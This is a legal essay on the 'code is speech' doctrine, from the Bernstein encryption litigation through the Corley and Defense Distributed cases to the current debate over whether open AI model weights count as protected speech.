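# "Code is speech": from Bernstein v. United States to the open-weights debate

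## Bernstein v. United States: how encryption source code came to be treated as speech

"Code is speech" is shorthand for the American legal argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code, so the government may not freely restrict its publication. The argument took shape in a lawsuit that Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, filed in February 1995 against the State Department and other agencies over their export controls on encryption. Bernstein won four rulings in a row, but they were narrower than the slogan suggests, and the most famous has had no legal force since September 1999.

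People now make the same argument about model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the working model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Whether weights resemble source code is a separate dispute, but both sides start from what the judges said about Bernstein's program.

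### The legal and technical terms

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Source code is therefore both functional, because it can make a machine do something, and expressive, because it can communicate ideas to a reader. Most of the Bernstein litigation was about how the law should treat something that is both.

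The slogan also conflates two legal questions that the law professor Robert Post distinguishes in *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* (2000): whether the First Amendment applies to something at all (coverage) and, if it does, whether a particular restriction is unlawful (protection). Contracts and product warnings consist of words, yet the government regulates them without any First Amendment analysis, so coverage doesn't extend to everything made of language. The government can also lawfully restrict some speech that the amendment does cover.

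The test the government must meet depends on the restriction. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government must show that it narrowly tailored the rule to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny is milder and applies to rules not aimed at content. Such a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than needed. The usual version of this test comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card.

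A prior restraint is a rule that requires official permission before publication. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional and distrust them more than punishment after the fact, because an official rather than a judge decides what the public sees. Bernstein's first victory only allowed his case to proceed. The three later rulings held the export rules unconstitutional as prior restraints, so the judges did not have to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

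### Snuffle and the export rules

Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, in response to export rules that controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. A hash function turns an input into an output of fixed and usually smaller size. With a one-way hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input, so it is useful for things like digital signatures. Bernstein thought the distinction in the rules was absurd, since anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Two people who shared a secret key could use the method to encrypt and decrypt a conversation character by character, without waiting for a whole message to finish.

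Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one and compiled the result. The Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), treats the program as a scientific demonstration and in part as a political statement about the rules.

Those rules were the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the State Department licensed exports of anything on the United States Munitions List. The list's category of "auxiliary military equipment" included cryptographic software that could keep information secret, with exceptions for uses such as cash machines. To justify the controls, a State Department official told the court that armies had used ciphers to hide their communications throughout history, and that the spread of good encryption would help foreign targets keep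 US intelligence from reading theirs. The rules also required Bernstein to register as an arms dealer before he could publish, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, a case page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether Snuffle needed a licence, and in August the department said it did. He asked again in 1993, listing five separate items, including his academic paper and a set of instructions in English, and the department classed all five as defence articles. It did not say until June 1995, four months after he sued, that it had meant only the two files of source code. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called this "disquieting" in her first ruling, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (April 1996).

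Posting the code online counted as export because people abroad could download it. ITAR defined export as sending a defence article out of the country "in any manner", which Patel read as apparently covering internet posts. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country or reach foreign nationals. The Commerce Department then explicitly defined the export of encryption software to include putting it on any site that people outside the United States could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against transfer abroad. It also denied encryption software the exceptions that other software had for material that was already public or came from fundamental research. In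 his order, Clinton justified the controls by the software's "functional capacity" rather than its informational value, and the government took the same position in court.

The EAR did not cover a book containing encryption source code, but did cover the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. At oral argument, the government's lawyers defended this distinction on the ground that turning a printed listing into working software took considerable skill. In her later ruling (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997), Patel rejected this argument because the rule would hold back only the inept, while the most worrying adversaries would take the trouble. The exemption was also unreliable, since the Commerce Department had reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could easily scan. Post offers a more charitable reading, in which the drafters exempted books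 because the First Amendment so obviously protects them. On that reading, though, it is hard to see why an article should lose this protection when its publisher puts it online.

### Patel's rulings of 1996 and 1997

The ruling of 15 April 1996 decided only whether the case could go ahead. The government wanted it dismissed, arguing that Snuffle was conduct and not speech. It relied on the Supreme Court's flag-burning cases, in which the test was whether an act carries a message that an audience is likely to understand. Patel replied that this test applies to acts, and Snuffle was writing. She found no "meaningful difference" between a computer language and German or French. She also held that code could be useful and still be speech, as recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are, and as is the music on a player-piano roll, which directs the instrument and not a musician. According to an EFF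 press release (1996), no American court had previously held source code to be speech under the First Amendment.

Patel went further: "Even object code, which directly instructs the computer, operates as a 'language.'" She reasoned that compiling only translates the source program into a form the machine can read. This is the most helpful sentence in the litigation for anyone who wants to extend the principle to things that only machines read, but it is weak support. Bernstein had submitted source code, so the ruling did not depend on the remark. In a footnote, Patel left open whether low-level languages, the ones closest to the machine, are speech. She closed by limiting her substantive holdings to the conclusions that source code is speech and that the court could hear the case.

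On 9 December 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the merits that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Bernstein had also argued for a right to speak confidentially, which would have protected encryption as a tool for private conversation. Patel declined to consider that argument and held that Snuffle was protected "not because it enables encryption, but because it is itself speech." The government had argued that its rules did not target the content of anyone's ideas. Patel considered this beside the point, because a licensing scheme without safeguards lets an official discriminate or simply delay, whatever the scheme was meant to do.

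By the end of that month, new Commerce Department rules had replaced the ones she struck down. Bernstein amended his complaint, the government conceded that the issues were basically unchanged, and on 25 August 1997 Patel held the encryption provisions of the EAR unconstitutional too. Her opinion complicates the slogan "code is speech," because she wrote that finding source code to be speech did not put encryption beyond all regulation. She faulted Bernstein for assuming that consequences stop mattering once something counts as speech, and the government for assuming it could separate code from its function. She wrote that the case was before her because "there is no clear line between communication and its consequences."

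Her injunction was also narrow, protecting only Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended it while the government appealed.

### The Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999

The appeal went to three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. On 6 May 1999 they ruled two to one for Bernstein, in an opinion by Judge Betty Fletcher.

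Bernstein challenged the rules on their face, meaning as invalid for everyone, without first applying for a licence. In a 1988 case about city permits for newspaper racks, the Supreme Court had set two conditions for bringing such a challenge against a licensing scheme. Officials must have substantial power to discriminate by content or viewpoint, and the scheme must have a "close enough nexus to expression" to create a real threat of censorship. The panel readily found the first condition met, because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no further guidance.

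The condition about expression was harder to settle. Fletcher relied on sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers, including Harold Abelson of MIT. Abelson explained that the definition of a square root doesn't include a way to find one. An ancient method is to guess, average the guess with the number divided by the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.417, which is close to the true value of about 1.414. Programming languages are a notation for this "how to" knowledge. Cryptographers need the notation because the strength of a cipher often depends on small details, and because colleagues can compile published code and try to break the cipher. The Ninth Circuit concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. It did not matter that Bernstein could have explained himself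 in English. Adam Smith wrote about economics without equations, but that would not justify requiring a license for economics papers that contain them.

The government's main reply was that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer without telling the user anything, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher answered first that source code cannot run a machine until someone compiles it. This seems the weaker answer, given how easy compiling is, and Patel had already dismissed as "specious" Bernstein's similar claim that code on paper is not functional at all. The opinion rests mainly on his second answer, that if "one drop of 'direct functionality'" were enough to remove protection, the government could license spoken words as soon as computers could respond to them.

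The government's lawyers also argued that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) were a law of general application, like a building code. A newspaper, they said, cannot challenge a building code on its face just because a hostile official might refuse it a permit for a printing plant. The panel disagreed because the EAR applied directly to a form of scientific writing and made the people who wrote it seek approval from the same officials repeatedly. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they had reason not to complain openly about the system, since complaining could hurt their next application.

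That left the question of whether the scheme had enough procedural protection to survive. The test comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which set three safeguards:

1. Any restraint before a court has ruled may last only for a brief, specified period.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must carry the burden of proof there.

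The EAR gave officials 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but set no deadline after a referral, and internal appeals had to finish only "within a reasonable time". The rules therefore failed the requirement of a brief, fixed period. They also barred judicial review of the final decision, which failed the requirement of quick access to a court. The panel did not decide whether the rules met the requirement that places a burden on the censor, because the justices had disagreed over whether it applies to every licensing scheme.

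Much of the outcome depended on how the government had drafted its rules and argued its case. Under the same reasoning, a licensing law with specific criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might have fared better. The government also never claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately harm national security, the narrow ground on which courts might allow a prior restraint. The opinion therefore offers little guidance on code that would do such harm.

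Judge Myron Bright cast the second vote with some hesitation. He joined Fletcher because programmers use source code to communicate with each other, but he also recognised the validity of the dissent's view that source code has a separate function, controlling computers, and is unprotected to that extent. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, accepted that source code can be speech and that Bernstein and other academics used it that way. He objected to striking down the rules for everybody because of their example. He wrote that encryption source code is mostly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that the overwhelming majority of people who want it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar challenge to a Seattle ordinance against sitting on pavements,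 although sitting can sometimes be a protest. The EAR also covered encryption hardware as well as software but did not cover printed articles, which suggested to him that it targeted function. He would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules violated his own rights.

Fletcher answered that Bernstein had filed extensive evidence of expressive use and the government had filed nothing to rebut it. That was a fair account of the record, but it does not fully answer Nelson's point about what most people do with encryption, which is hard to dispute. Post thinks both camps went wrong by asking what code is. A film projector is a machine, yet the First Amendment would cover a law requiring a licence to run one, because of what the law would do to cinema. On Post's view, source code that someone publishes as part of a discussion is covered, on paper or online, while code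 that a seller ships to customers who load it and never read it looks, on its face, no different from hardware. Post concedes that the line would be messy to enforce.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had offered evidence that object code was used expressively in cryptography. It also did not hold that all software is expressive, adding that "Much of it surely is not." The remedy was broader than this reasoning. Patel's declaration also covered encryption object code and devices, and the panel let it stand because the rules were so interwoven that the judges would have had to rewrite them line by line to strike down only the parts covering source code.

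### The withdrawal and the end of the case

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger, eleven-judge panel. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit granted the request and withdrew the May opinion in a short order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Lawyers can still borrow reasoning from a withdrawn opinion, but no court has to follow it. The summary on EFF's case page ends with the 1999 victory and doesn't mention the withdrawal.

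The larger panel never heard the case. On 14 January 2000 (the date in EFF's index of the filings), the government changed its encryption rules again, adding what Bernstein calls "a big exception" on his website, cr.yp.to. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes the change as looser oversight of open-source encryption software. Bernstein asked the Ninth Circuit to let Patel examine the new rules, and on 11 April 2000 the court dismissed the appeal and sent the case back to her. A week earlier, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, so the principle had appellate support, though not from Bernstein's case.

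Accounts of how the case ended differ, but Bernstein's records show that it was dismissed, not settled. He filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that even the relaxed rules were too burdensome. At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them about every change to an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers needed no licence. Bernstein's press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (cr.yp.to, 2003) reports that Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the suit. She wrote that Bernstein could return to court if he ever faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

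According to Bernstein's site, the case was dismissed because the dispute was not ripe. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead reports that Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing. The sentence Bernstein quotes from the order fits ripeness better. The Clearinghouse dates the decision to 8 July 2003. McCullagh (2003), reporting for CNET, dates the dismissal to 15 October, but that was the day of the press release and may simply be when the news came out. On either account, Patel did not decide whether the relaxed rules were constitutional.

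## Later rulings on when code is protected

Because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, the law on code comes mostly from other courts. They broadly agree that code can be speech, but this has helped publishers less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Since February 2026, there has also been an unresolved dispute over whether a publisher must first show that a particular file expresses anything.

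### The other encryption cases

The government won the first ruling on its encryption rules. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a floppy disk of source code that already appeared in a printed book. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but restricted export of the disk. In March 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling for Bernstein, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., upheld that decision in *Karn v. Department of State*. The court assumed, without deciding, that source code containing English comments was speech, but found that the rules passed intermediate scrutiny.

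Some commentators thought the court had assumed too much. In *Free Speech to a Machine* (2000), Moerke argued that encryption source code is not speech, but might deserve some First Amendment protection because encryption lets people speak privately. That is close to the argument for confidential speech that Patel had declined to consider.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its export controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it included controlled software. Junger sued and lost in the trial court, which thought the functional side of source code overshadowed the expressive side.

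On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the lower court in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange facts and ideas about their craft. He wrote that what the code can make a machine do matters later, when a court asks whether the government has justified its rule. At that stage he would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the harms are real and that the rule will directly reduce them.

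Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found the record insufficient to decide whether it did here. The Commerce Department had also just relaxed its rules, so he sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones. Junger therefore won on what Post calls coverage, but the court did not rule that he could put his programs online.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected in *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000) that Martin's reasoning would cover almost anything. A padlock can convey ideas about padlocks, and a locksmith may learn more by taking one apart than by reading about it, but that doesn't make selling padlocks a form of speech. Kerr also observed that robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach others how to do it.

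This is a good objection to the sentence on which Martin rested his holding. It does less damage to the result, because programmers do write source code for each other to read, and the government had conceded that scholars use encryption code this way. People seldom use padlocks to exchange ideas, so the two differ in how they are used, but Martin's test did not take use into account.

### DVD decryption in *Corley*

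Film studios encrypt DVDs to stop people copying them. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted online the source code and object code of DeCSS, a program that removed that encryption. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools for getting around such protections. The trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS and to stop knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. He acknowledged that copies were already all over the internet, but hoped the order would deter others.

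The appeal went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Its ruling of 29 November 2001, *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley*, takes a broad view of what code the First Amendment covers. The judges reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would be as much speech as the same novel in English. They also had undisputed evidence that experienced programmers often read object code. The *Bernstein* panel had expressed no opinion on object code.

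The judges in *Corley* treated only some uses of code as speech. A year earlier, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, the same court had considered Recurrence, a program that gave instructions on when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow it with "no second-guessing". The court held that the government could require the sellers to register as trading advisers, because instructions meant to be followed mechanically did not serve the purposes of free speech, even when they were in words. The *Corley* judges concluded from this that a programmer who sends commands to a computer is never speaking in the constitutional sense. A programmer who addresses the program's user may or may not be speaking, and one who addresses another programmer can be, if the code conveys information a person can understand.

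DeCSS qualified on that last ground, so the outcome depended on how strictly the court would review the ban. The defendants argued that code should be treated like a blueprint or a recipe. The Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a recipe produces nothing until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas code can make a computer perform a task at once, with little more from the user than a click.

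Because the DMCA targeted what DeCSS did rather than the information it conveyed to a reader, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. The defendants had suggested no narrower way to stop the instant worldwide spread of a working decryption tool. The order also stopped programmers from studying DeCSS on Corley's site, which the court accepted as a side effect.

*Corley* is therefore a problem for anyone who relies on "code is speech" as a complete argument. The court agreed with the publisher that code is speech, but the publisher still had to take the code down. The ruling is nevertheless compatible with *Bernstein*, because the DMCA did not require programmers to get official permission before publishing.

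### The first lawsuit over gun files

The leading dispute now concerns computer files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take them down because posting them might violate ITAR, the same arms regulations it had applied to Snuffle. Defense Distributed complied and later sued, asking for a preliminary injunction to let it publish while the case continued.

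In September 2016, in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one to grant a preliminary injunction that would have let the company Defense Distributed post its files for 3D-printed guns online. The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would make the company wait for a final judgment, while wrongly granting it would leave the files online permanently, even if the company later lost. It did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the company was likely to win. Judge Edith Jones dissented and would have treated the government's action as a prior restraint on speech.

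The majority's reasoning applies only to interim orders, not to the final outcome of a case. It is still a serious obstacle for publishers, because nobody can recall a dangerous file once people have copied it, and a lawsuit can take years.

The State Department settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 on terms that would have let the company publish its printable-gun files. That July, New Jersey's attorney general threatened in a letter to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for use by the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

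In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence or registration. The same law made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 but screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

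The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged New Jersey's actions in Texas and later also in New Jersey. A Texas judge transferred the claims to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was wrong and had the Texas court ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey court refused. In September 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the complaint because it did not explain what was expressive about the files. The judge invited the plaintiffs to add the missing facts, but they appealed on the complaint as it stood.

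### The Third Circuit's test

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause wrote for a unanimous panel that code can be speech but that "coverage cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional." The person invoking the First Amendment must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not apply to purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

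Krause adopted Kerr's objection to *Junger*, quoting his bank robbery example and his remark that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the concept of kicking. She also rejected Martin's comparison of code with sheet music. A score has no purely functional use, she wrote, because playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If code were always speech, a ban on distributing ransomware would face a First Amendment challenge from the start.

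The plaintiffs also argued that the files were speech because they contained information. Krause responded by citing cases about navigational charts. In one, the Ninth Circuit had compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, a technical tool that people rely on, and contrasted the chart with a book about mushrooms. On that reasoning, a file can contain a lot of information and still be a product.

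To decide whether code is covered, Krause told courts to look at:

1. its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
2. how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
4. its purpose, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
5. what it communicates, if anything.

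Krause did not rank these items or say how many a plaintiff needs. A publisher of model weights suing in one of the circuit's states would have to work through the same list.

The complaint failed for two reasons. It did not identify which files the New Jersey law prohibited. It listed many formats and mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, which might have meant printing instructions or an essay on the gun's history. Some items, such as a text file about federal firearms law, were plainly outside the statute. The complaint distinguished computer-aided design files, used to build and alter digital models, from computer-aided manufacturing files, which are ready to load into a printer, but it did not identify which of the company's files belonged to each group.

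Even if the ban covered some files, the complaint did not explain what made them expressive. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". Courts disregard such bare conclusions when deciding whether a complaint can proceed, and once Krause set them aside, the complaint contained nothing about what a reader would learn from the files. Bernstein, by contrast, had sworn statements from cryptographers describing how they used source code in their work.

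Wilson rejected this account of the complaint, telling Courthouse News that "We described what they did" and calling the ruling a deliberate evasion. The complaint did contain some technical description, stating that the files "do not self-execute" and that turning one into a gun takes further software, equipment and human judgment. But that description mostly shows that the files are less automatic than ordinary software. It doesn't identify anyone who reads the files to learn something, and the plaintiffs had passed up a chance to add that.

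Some supporters of the New Jersey law have overstated the result too. Everytown, a gun-control group that filed a brief supporting the state, titled an article *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. The panel did not decide whether printable-gun files are speech or whether the state could justify its ban. It rejected a claim that the statute was too vague, and it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring a Second Amendment claim because they had not alleged that the law had stopped any of them from printing a gun.

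### Before or after coverage

The plaintiffs want the Supreme Court to resolve what they say is a conflict between appeals courts. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), their lawyers, Blackman and Flores, describe it as a disagreement over when in the analysis courts should consider code's function. The *Junger* court treated source code as covered by the First Amendment and would weigh its function when judging the government's justification. The Third Circuit treats function as a reason to require evidence of expression before the government has to justify anything.

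For example, suppose someone posts a printable model of the Liberator's frame with no commentary. A printer owner can use the file to make the part, and an engineer can open it in design software, measure it and see how the designer tried to make plastic withstand a gunshot. The publisher sues New Jersey and alleges only that the file expresses technical and political ideas.

If a court extended *Junger* to this file, it would reason that engineers can use such models to exchange ideas, and hold that the First Amendment covers the file. New Jersey would then have to defend its law, probably under intermediate scrutiny. It would argue that the files let people make untraceable guns without a background check. The publisher could reply that the state already bans printing guns without a license, so it has less need to ban the files. New Jersey might well win, as the studios did in *Corley*,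 but it would have to show that the harm was real and that the ban would reduce it.

Under the Third Circuit's approach, the court first asks who uses the file, what they use it for, and what they learn from it. The complaint lacks these facts, so the publisher loses and New Jersey never has to produce any evidence. If the complaint also described engineers who study and modify the model, and explained what they learn from it, the file would have a good chance of passing the threshold, and the rest of the case would look much the same in either circuit. The order of the questions matters most for files that people mainly run, and for plaintiffs who offer little evidence that anyone reads their files.

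Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit should have treated code as speech first and then asked when the government may punish it. Courts already take this approach to incitement and threats, although both can cause serious harm. They add that the new test requires plaintiffs to put expert-level technical detail in a complaint, before the case has properly begun.

The analogy helps them only up to a point. Threats are words addressed to people, so nobody doubts that they communicate, but whether a file sent to a printer communicates is in dispute. The complaint about technical detail seems more persuasive for an outsider challenging a law than for a company describing its own products.

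The conflict is also less clear than the petitioners suggest. *Junger* was about source code, and Krause noted that design and manufacturing files may not fit the usual division between source code and object code. A court could follow *Junger* and still ask whether these files are comparable to source code. The petitioners ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", which assumes the fact that Krause found missing from the complaint.

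Blackman and Flores also claim support from *Corley* and from *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a 2022 case in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that other appeals courts agreed that writing and communicating code is protected speech. But the government had conceded in *Green* that the First Amendment covers code, so the court did not have to decide that question. *Corley* partly supports each side. When programmers used code to communicate with each other, the court treated it as covered speech and only then weighed its function, but it held that commands to a computer were not speech at all.

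Martin's rule and Krause's nonetheless differ, and the difference has already affected another case. In *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*, decided two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal trial court in Florida called Krause's approach "persuasive". It applied her five factors and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not pleaded enough facts.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

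The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August (No. 26-184). The Court turns down most petitions. The plaintiffs also ask whether the New Jersey court could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit ruled the transfer unlawful. The justices could take up that question alone, and if the plaintiffs won on it, the case could go back to Texas without any ruling on code.

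New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Supreme Court asked it for a response on 24 September, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). Such a request shows that at least one justice wanted to hear the state's side before voting, but the Court still rejects many petitions after requesting a response. The plaintiffs' refusal to amend their complaint may make the Court less likely to take the case, since the justices would have to decide when code is speech with very little information about the code. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November, and as of 2 December the docket showed no decision on the petition.

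## Are model weights speech? The arguments on each side

*If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, an op-ed from the Garrison Center, a libertarian group, applies the slogan to AI as a syllogism: code is speech, AI models are code, so AI models are speech. The op-ed bases the claim that code is speech on the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein*, as though that ruling still stood. The claim that models are code is also doubtful, since some of the most careful advocates of protecting weights deny it.

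### The advocates' case

In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, joined Mozilla and others in warning by letter that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue." CDT also filed its own longer comment.

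CDT (2024) begins with the software around a model. Most of it is source code, so the First Amendment probably protects it under *Junger*. But CDT overstates the ruling when it reports that the Sixth Circuit found the government had failed to justify its export rules, a question Martin's opinion left open.

CDT is more cautious about the weights themselves. It calls them "not code but more akin to a very complex machine-readable database" of connections between pieces of words. That description is loose, because most weights are multipliers in a long chain of arithmetic, and no single one records a link between two words. CDT concedes that people cannot read weights directly, and that this may matter because earlier courts cared that some programmers could read source code.

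It then argues that weights may be more expressive than encryption code because they reflect a vast amount of human language and imagery. Inference software, the program that runs a model, "reads" the weights and gives users essays, pictures or explanations. But this describes what the outputs communicate, which doesn't establish that the weights communicate it too. A film reel also needs a machine to play it, but the reel already contains the film, whereas a language model's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks a question.

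In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis separates a model's algorithms from its weights. He argues that algorithms are instructions, and that courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on distributing instructions. The weights of a large language model, in his view, are data that encode a huge body of "pure speech", so limits on creating or distributing them should face strict scrutiny. He confines this argument to language models, and assumes that a model of the game Go or of protein folding has whatever protection scientific data has.

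Paradis also argues that weights carry a point of view that people select when they choose the training text. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. To the objection that people can't read weights, he replies that nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. He admits that a language model abstracts from its source far more than a CD does, but sees no reason in existing law why that should matter.

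The difference between a model and a CD probably matters, because decoding a CD returns the recording that somebody put on it, while running a model returns text that may match nothing in the training data. Paradis's claim that models deserve at least as much protection as "the sum of their parts" is also too broad, because it would cover spam filters. Engineers train spam filters on people's emails, and few would say that this makes the filters pure speech.

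Paradis's inference from pure speech to strict scrutiny is also doubtful. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied a milder test to New York City's control of the volume at park concerts, because the city was not objecting to what the bands played. A limit on a model's size might get similar treatment. His argument is stronger against laws about the ideas in a model, such as China's requirement that AI systems adhere to "socialist core values".

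### The case against

The main reply to the NTIA letter is *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. He reads *Bernstein* narrowly: "Just because something is code does not mean that it is not speech." Whether a particular piece of code is speech is a separate question. Drawing on Kerr's padlock example, he argues that the First Amendment covers code only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one.

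That rule is stricter than the one either appeals court used. The trial judge in *Junger* reasoned similarly, and the Sixth Circuit reversed him. Even Krause, in the Third Circuit, asked only whether the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas.

Rozenshtein's argument about weights may not depend on so strict a rule. He writes that people use weights to make computers perform inference and cannot use them to communicate with each other. He prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer would learn nothing from the list of numbers.

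In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) defended a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They argued that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them and no human can read them. Salib makes the same point in a law review article, where he describes AI code as learned by the system, not programmed by a person.

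The three authors also say that weights fail the Supreme Court's flag-burning test for communicative conduct, which requires a particular message that viewers would probably understand. Patel refused to apply this test to Snuffle. Martin quoted a later Supreme Court opinion that called Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" "unquestionably shielded", although neither has a clear message. Weights may not be writing or art, but lacking a clear message can't be enough to exclude them from protection.

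Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which is nearly the opposite of Paradis's conclusion. Engineers write training and inference algorithms in readable languages, teach them in graduate courses and argue about them, but nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter. The code cases support Mark and Scher better than Paradis on this point, because the courts in *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* all relied on the fact that programmers use code to communicate with each other.

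Their comparison of weights with object code is weaker. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the panel expressed no opinion on whether it was protected. Rozenshtein similarly says that courts have avoided repeating Patel's remark that object code is a language. But in *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated some uses of object code as speech, so resembling object code doesn't settle whether weights are speech.

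Mark and Scher want the government to be able to stop dangerous releases, and they think a licensing scheme could survive even if courts decided that weights are speech. The scheme would need clear standards and the safeguards from *Freedman*. CDT opposes broad restrictions on open models but gives NTIA similar advice on designing a licensing scheme.

Classifying AI research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to require proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Their main example of a court accepting such a claim is a 1979 order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the information. On their view, a paper explaining how to train a dangerous model would have more protection than the model itself.

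### Does it matter that nobody can read the file?

Rozenshtein anticipates the objection that weights are scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer also means nothing to someone looking at it, yet a ban on publishing it would look like a ban on science. He answers that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to make a computer do something and seldom use them as a description of the world.

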